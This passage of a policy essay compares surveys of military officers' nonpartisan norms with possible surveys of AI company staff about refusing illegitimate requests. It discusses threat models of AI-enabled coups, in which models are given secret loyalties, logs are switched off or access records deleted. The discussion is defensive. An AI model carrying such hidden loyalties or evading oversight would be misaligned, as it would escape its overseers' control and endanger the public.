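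These allegations come from the opposing party, and Kelly has his own legal dispute with Hegseth. They don't establish that anyone lost a promotion because of a donation or party registration. Still, an officer who has read about them might sensibly decline to name a party on a Pentagon form.

Donation and registration records are risky even without a survey, because anyone who knows an officer's name can look them up. Researchers can unintentionally make this easier. A file that matches the Senate's promotion lists to voter registrations would help them study bias in promotions, but an official could use the same file to block every Democrat. Researchers who build such a file should publish only totals and delete the names once they have checked the matches.

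The danger of a survey depends on whether anyone can connect answers to people. FVAP stores names separately from answers and lets outside researchers use the data only in a secure environment, for analyses it has approved. It still warns participants of some risk of being identified. Someone could easily identify a female colonel from a file that lists rank, sex, service and base, even with her name removed. A survey of political norms should therefore collect less detail than FVAP does and keep no key that links answers to names.

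### Whether the answers predict conduct

Surveys can help monitor nonpartisan norms only if officers' answers bear some relation to their behavior. The UMass Amherst poll on illegal orders found that 80 percent of the troops surveyed understood their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even when ordered otherwise. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab that ran the poll, called the question of whether they would disobey "murkier". A critic of the West Point survey made a similar point to Military Times about cadets faced with a doubtful order.

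Stated intentions can be poor predictors of behavior, even when little is at stake. In October 2016, about 34 percent of the troops in a Military Times poll planned to vote for a third-party candidate. Exit polls later found that only about 5 percent of veterans and military members had done so. Most people in the exit-poll group were probably veterans, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

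Officers who sincerely support the norm can also misjudge their own impartiality. *The Danger of Military Partisanship*, an article in Small Wars Journal, argues that most officers may want to keep politics out of their work, but that partisanship still shapes their professional judgment without their noticing, including their judgment about whether to use force. Researchers could test this by asking officers to assess the same war plan, telling half that it came from a Republican administration and half that it came from a Democratic one. If officers who say they support the norm show as much bias as those who don't, the survey question is a poor measure of impartial advice.

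For everyday conduct, the obvious test is whether stated support predicts later violations. Take 10,000 hypothetical officers:

| | Officers | Violations in a year | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support the norm | 8,000 | 16 | 0.2% |
| Don't support it | 2,000 | 12 | 0.6% |

The survey answers predict conduct here, since officers who do not support the norm are three times as likely to violate it. Yet supporters commit more than half of the violations, and 1,988 of the 2,000 non-supporters did not violate the norm. A survey can therefore be good enough to monitor the officer corps as a whole but useless for identifying which officers will violate the norm, which is another argument against using it for promotions.

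The example also shows that counting violations adds little in the short run. If support fell from 80 to 75 percent and the two rates stayed the same, violations would rise from 28 to 30, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

Testing whether individuals' answers predict their later violations would require a key linking survey responses to personnel records, which an anonymous survey avoids. Researchers could more safely compare units, checking whether battalions with weaker support for the norm in one year have more violations in the next. They would need to allow for strict commanders, who may both strengthen the norm and write up more offenders, which could make units with the strongest norms look the worst. Soldiers' reports of what they have seen would depend less on the commander's strictness than official records would.

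Researchers can also test such a survey against events. If the soldiers at Fort Bragg had answered one a few months before the president's speech there in June 2025, researchers could have checked whether the units that cheered had shown weaker support for the nonpartisan norm. They would have had to state how large a difference they expected before looking at the data, because otherwise almost any result could seem to confirm the survey.

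Serious tests of obedience are too rare to show whether officers' survey answers predict what they would do in one. The West Point graduates of 1861 had to choose a side at great personal sacrifice, but nobody had asked them about their loyalties in advance. A modern survey could accurately predict political posts and pressure on colleagues without showing what a colonel would do after receiving a partisan order from someone who controls the colonel's next promotion.

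## Which of these methods could work for staff at AI companies

An officer who wants to misuse an army needs many soldiers to cooperate, and some may refuse. *AI-enabled coups*, by the research organization Forethought, warns that very advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could have an AI workforce loyal only to them, an AI system could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that surpasses top human experts at strategy, weapons development or hacking. Forethought thinks heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to stage such a coup.

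Until AI does all the work of building AI, anyone who wanted to take secret control of a model would still need some employees to train a secret loyalty into it, hand over access or switch off the logs. A few engineers could do this for a founder, a political faction or themselves. Whether they would agree is close to the question researchers have been asking about military officers.

### What to measure instead of party neutrality

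AI staff have no professional duty to serve both parties equally. The nearest equivalent to an officer's neutrality would be a willingness to refuse and report illegitimate requests, and to put the law above loyalty to an employer or founder.

Surveys need separate questions about whether staff would refuse an instruction and whether they would report it. Suppose a founder asks an engineer to make a model follow the founder's secret instructions. The engineer refuses but tells nobody. A second engineer does the same, and a third agrees. The refusals have delayed the plan by perhaps a week, but it might have been stopped if either engineer had told the board.

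"Illegitimate" is as vague as "partisan order," so a questionnaire would have to describe particular requests, such as:

- hiding an instruction in a model and lying to the board about it;
- giving one candidate's campaign a hacking tool that the company keeps from everyone else;
- deleting access records before an investigation.

The list should leave out an open decision to sell AI to the Pentagon. Many employees object to such sales, but a company can lawfully make them, and a survey that included them would partly measure opinions about the military. The list should include requests from colleagues with a good cause, because an engineer who would secretly alter a model to prevent a war is also putting private judgment above the law.

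Engineers, unlike officers, commit no crime by refusing a lawful instruction, but speaking out can cost them money. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

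### What existing surveys cover

No published survey appears to have asked staff at AI companies whether they would refuse or report an illegitimate request. The available surveys mostly cover opinions about AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In a 2022 survey, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent (Fortune, 2026).

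Staff members' opinions about AI risk are poor evidence of whether they would obey. A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone might refuse to help a founder seize control of it, or might help because the founder seems more careful than competitors.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent fear of losing shares. But the question covered "safety, capability, or accuracy" concerns, so someone who once kept quiet about an inflated sales figure counts the same as someone who kept quiet about a dangerous flaw. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than the few thousand people who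 build the most powerful models. The survey is weak evidence of how common silence is, though the reasons people gave are believable.

The most relevant effort is an anonymous survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) with Coventry University. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers their concerns, what stops them from speaking up and where they would take a concern. AIWI has promised a report but does not seem to have published any results.

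Companies may survey their own staff on these subjects, but none has published the answers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) singles out xAI for mentioning employee surveys in its safety policy, but those surveys ask staff to predict developments in AI, so they don't cover these subjects. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes 16 questions about whistleblowing policies, which the companies answered rather than their staff.

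Journalists provide some of the missing evidence. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. That is enough to establish that some insiders are alarmed, but people who talk to reporters are not a representative sample of staff.

### Open letters

Staff at AI companies often sign public letters, and the lists of signatories are the largest public record of their professional opinions. In July 2026, employees of several companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. A copy of the signatory list made that month, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir 2026), has 1,134 signatures: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere. The total later passed 1,300.

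The letter's signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with the chief executive, and may have done so out of conviction, loyalty or both. The signatures therefore can't be used to identify who would stand up to the company's leaders.

An earlier letter is better evidence. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept military uses that Anthropic had refused. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their own leaders to refuse too, citing mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous killing. Axios reported more than 200 signatures (*Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026), Engadget more than 450 (*Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*), and Fortune (2026) nearly 900 by March 10. The count probably rose because more people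 heard about the letter, so the increase isn't good evidence that opinions changed.

About half of the early signatories of the February letter gave their names, compared with 76 percent of those who signed the July letter. People may be more willing to sign openly when their bosses have signed too, but the letters also covered different subjects and drew signatories from different companies, mostly Google in February and mostly Anthropic and OpenAI in July. If organizers always offered an anonymous option and reported its use by company, the share of anonymous signatories could become a rough measure of fear among each company's staff.

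Signing the letter is weak evidence that someone would refuse the request if it were made to them. Hundreds of people signed together, in public, and nobody had asked them personally. An engineer whom a founder approaches in private would have to refuse alone. Staff who didn't sign are even harder to interpret, since they may have disagreed, been afraid or never seen the letter.

### Donation records

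Federal donation records work better for AI staff than for officers in one respect, because listing "Anthropic" as an employer is more informative than listing "government." Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found 302 donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI employees, worth more than $300,000. Anthropic's donors gave an average of more than $12,500, which implies about 70 donors.

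The donation records contain mistakes. They listed one donor as an OpenAI employee on $17,500 of donations, over 5 percent of the OpenAI total, although the donor had left for Anthropic in 2024. Transformer's donation tracker lists one Anthropic researcher under two versions of the same name. With so few donors, such errors matter more than they would in a study of the whole Army.

Large gifts also distort the totals. About 60 percent of the $5.29 million that the tracker attributes to individuals at Anthropic came from six donations to one political committee, including $1 million from the chief executive. At Google DeepMind, one engineer gave $250,000 of the roughly $320,000 that employees donated to federal races, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

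Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, had championed a state law on AI safety. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political network that spent $6 million against Bores. Sixteen OpenAI employees gave Bores a combined $86,000. At Anthropic, 45 employees gave him $254,000, but they were on the same side as their chief executive.

Loyalty to Brockman can't explain the OpenAI donations, so they are modest evidence of independence, but only for 16 people at a company that employs thousands. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that these donors had strong opinions, money and presumably job security. A new engineer who can't afford to lose the job may be easier to pressure, and is unlikely to appear in the donation records.

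A donation also doesn't show much about how someone would respond to an illegitimate request. Someone can favor strict AI laws and still help a trusted colleague evade them. The records are worth keeping for studies of political opinion at AI companies. But they would be a poor way to judge anyone's integrity, and the tracker already lists donors by name.

### Norm questions without a common code

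Surveys of officers can ask about rules that every officer is supposed to know, such as Directive 1344.10, but AI companies have no shared equivalent. *AI labs' internal channels*, AIWI's review of seven companies, found that their reporting systems differed widely in what they covered, how they protected staff from retaliation and how independent the reviewers were. AIWI judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive after the company expanded it (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, AIWI 2026).

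Answers to "Would you use your company's reporting channel?" are hard to compare because employees can say no for different reasons. An employee might be disloyal to the public, or might say no because the channel leads to the manager who made the request. Answers to "Should staff refuse illegal requests?" would barely differ, since almost everyone will say yes.

As with officers, asking staff what would happen after a particular act would be more useful. One question could be, "Suppose a colleague tells the board that the founder asked for a hidden instruction in a model. Would the colleague still have a job in six months?"

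Staff may not know what their colleagues think, though. One person told Fortune (2026) that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program. The organizers of the February letter wanted employees to know where others stood, and a survey could show them. If staff underestimate how many colleagues would support someone who refused, publishing the true figure might make refusal easier, but a low figure might encourage a plotter.

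Staff can answer questions about an imaginary request without revealing company secrets, but confidentiality agreements might prevent them from describing what they have witnessed. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests managers explain exactly what the agreements cover and recommends anonymous surveys and private interviews to reduce self-censorship. A company could go further and promise in writing that answering the survey won't breach any agreement.

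Staff have reasons to doubt such promises. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections, and she denies the misconduct it alleged. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's more recent firings show the danger of letting companies supervise themselves. Koch helps whistleblowers and so is not a neutral source, but employees can become cautious even without proof of retaliation.

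Turnover makes trends hard to follow. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) is about a researcher who resigned over safety after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. An annual survey could have missed him. If 30 percent of a team leaves each year and everyone is equally likely to go, 49 percent of the original members are left after two years. The survey would need to run at least twice a year and, as with officers, include people who leave.

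### Scenario experiments

Scenario experiments suit AI companies better because they don't depend on a shared code of conduct. Researchers can look for a double standard without first settling what the right answer is. Half the staff might read that the founder wants secret access to a model in order to help a political ally, and the other half that the founder wants this access in order to stop a dangerous competitor. If far more people would comply in the second case, their respect for the rules depends on the cause.

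The experiment could also vary whether the request comes from a founder, a government official or a friend on the safety team. If a survey mentions only chief executives, staff who distrust their own chief executive may look more independent than they are.

The main difficulty is that teams are small. If 160 people answer, 80 for each version, and about 20 percent would comply, the margin of error on the difference between the versions is about 12 points. With 1,600 answers pooled from several companies, it would fall to about 4. Pooling also protects the participants because nobody could tell which company had the worst results, but a regulator would want to know that.

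A staged request would come closer to measuring conduct. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. An outside tester could have someone ask for access without the required approval, and record how many people refused and how many reported it. Staff would have to know in advance that such tests take place, and too many tests would damage their relations with honest managers.

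### Two examples for a team of 200

A list experiment is nearly useless in a team of 200, though it could suit people afraid of their employer because it hides each person's answer in a count of statements. With 100 people per version of the list and a standard deviation of one item, the margin of error is about 28 percentage points, so with an estimate of 5 percent, the true share could plausibly be anything from zero to 33 percent. If three people in the team would help with an illegitimate request, they would raise the average count by 0.015, while the typical chance difference between the two groups would be about nine times as large.

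A list experiment would need about 6,100 people to get the margin of error down to 5 points, so it would make sense only across the whole industry. Randomized response, with the die described earlier, would have a margin of about 8 points in the team of 200. That is much narrower, but still too wide to distinguish three people from none.

A direct question avoids this noise but runs into nonresponse. Suppose all 200 people receive the survey, 160 answer, and 3 admit that they would comply. The 40 others might all refuse such a request or might all agree to it:

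| | People who would comply | Share of the team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of the 40 would comply | 3 | 1.5% |
| All of the 40 would comply | 43 | 21.5% |

So the true share lies between 1.5 and 21.5 percent, even if every answer is honest. The upper figure is very unlikely, but the answers don't rule it out. If 190 people answered and 3 admitted they would comply, the upper limit would fall to 6.5 percent. In a small team, persuading another 30 people to respond improves the estimate more than any cleverly designed question.

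Dishonest answers are the greater problem. People who plan to help a founder break the law have a strong reason to say they wouldn't, and if they lie, the survey results don't give an upper limit on how many staff would help.

### Why a good average can hide a few people

In an army, the average soldier's attitude often matters most. If three quarters of soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd, a general has a serious problem. The average may matter less at an AI company, because a plot might need only enough people to change a model and hide the change.

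If 195 people in a team of 200 honestly rated their willingness to refuse at 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the other five rated theirs at 0, the average would be 9.75. That is a high score, but the five might be enough to do what the others refused to do. Surveying only part of the team makes the problem worse, because a random sample of 50 from the 200 has a 42 percent chance of missing every member of a group of three.

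The average does help estimate the risk of discovery. Suppose a plot requires the founder to approach five randomly chosen staff. If 90 percent of staff would report it, the chance that all five stay silent is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If only 30 percent would report it, the chance is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent.

But a founder would choose people deliberately, not at random. Even if 90 percent of the team would report the plot, 20 people would not, and the founder needs only five. Anyone who could see individual answers would know whom to approach, so a survey meant to detect the danger would increase it. Using the answers this way would be worse than the loyalty tests that officers fear.

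A company can do more about a small group by limiting what its members can do. If changing a model requires approval from two people in different departments, one disloyal engineer cannot change it alone. Reporting systems also help. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It concluded that whistleblower programs are likely to work better if they offer payment, protection and anonymous reporting. The cases leave out people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, but a survey could at least ask such people why.

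### Who could run a survey

The company itself is the worst choice, since its leaders are among the people whose requests the survey is about. The main alternatives are:

| Who | Main advantage | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit or university | Doesn't depend on the company | No staff list |
| Outside auditor | Could get the staff list and require access | The company pays |
| Government agency | Could compel cooperation | Officials might make illegitimate requests themselves |

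AIWI's survey illustrates the first row. Every question is optional, including which company the respondent works for. AIWI relies on its recruitment methods, trivia that only insiders would know, and checks for contradictory answers to exclude impostors, much as Grewal did in Algeria. It promises "no metadata collection" but says elsewhere that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. These statements may be compatible, but a nervous engineer could reasonably want an explanation.

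Outside auditors are about to become available. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story from December 2026, reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. Each company will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

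The auditors' job is to monitor the safety of models, and neither account mentions surveying staff. An auditor could still justify a survey by arguing that a model's safety depends on the people who can alter it. As in the design for officers, the auditor could supply the names, a university could keep the answers, and the board committee could receive only totals for large groups.

The committee would need to see the results before the chief executive does. A company could also replace an auditor who asked awkward questions about its founder, unless the contract made that difficult. Six auditing contracts are due within weeks, and a clause on staff surveys would be much easier to include now than after an auditor has found a problem.
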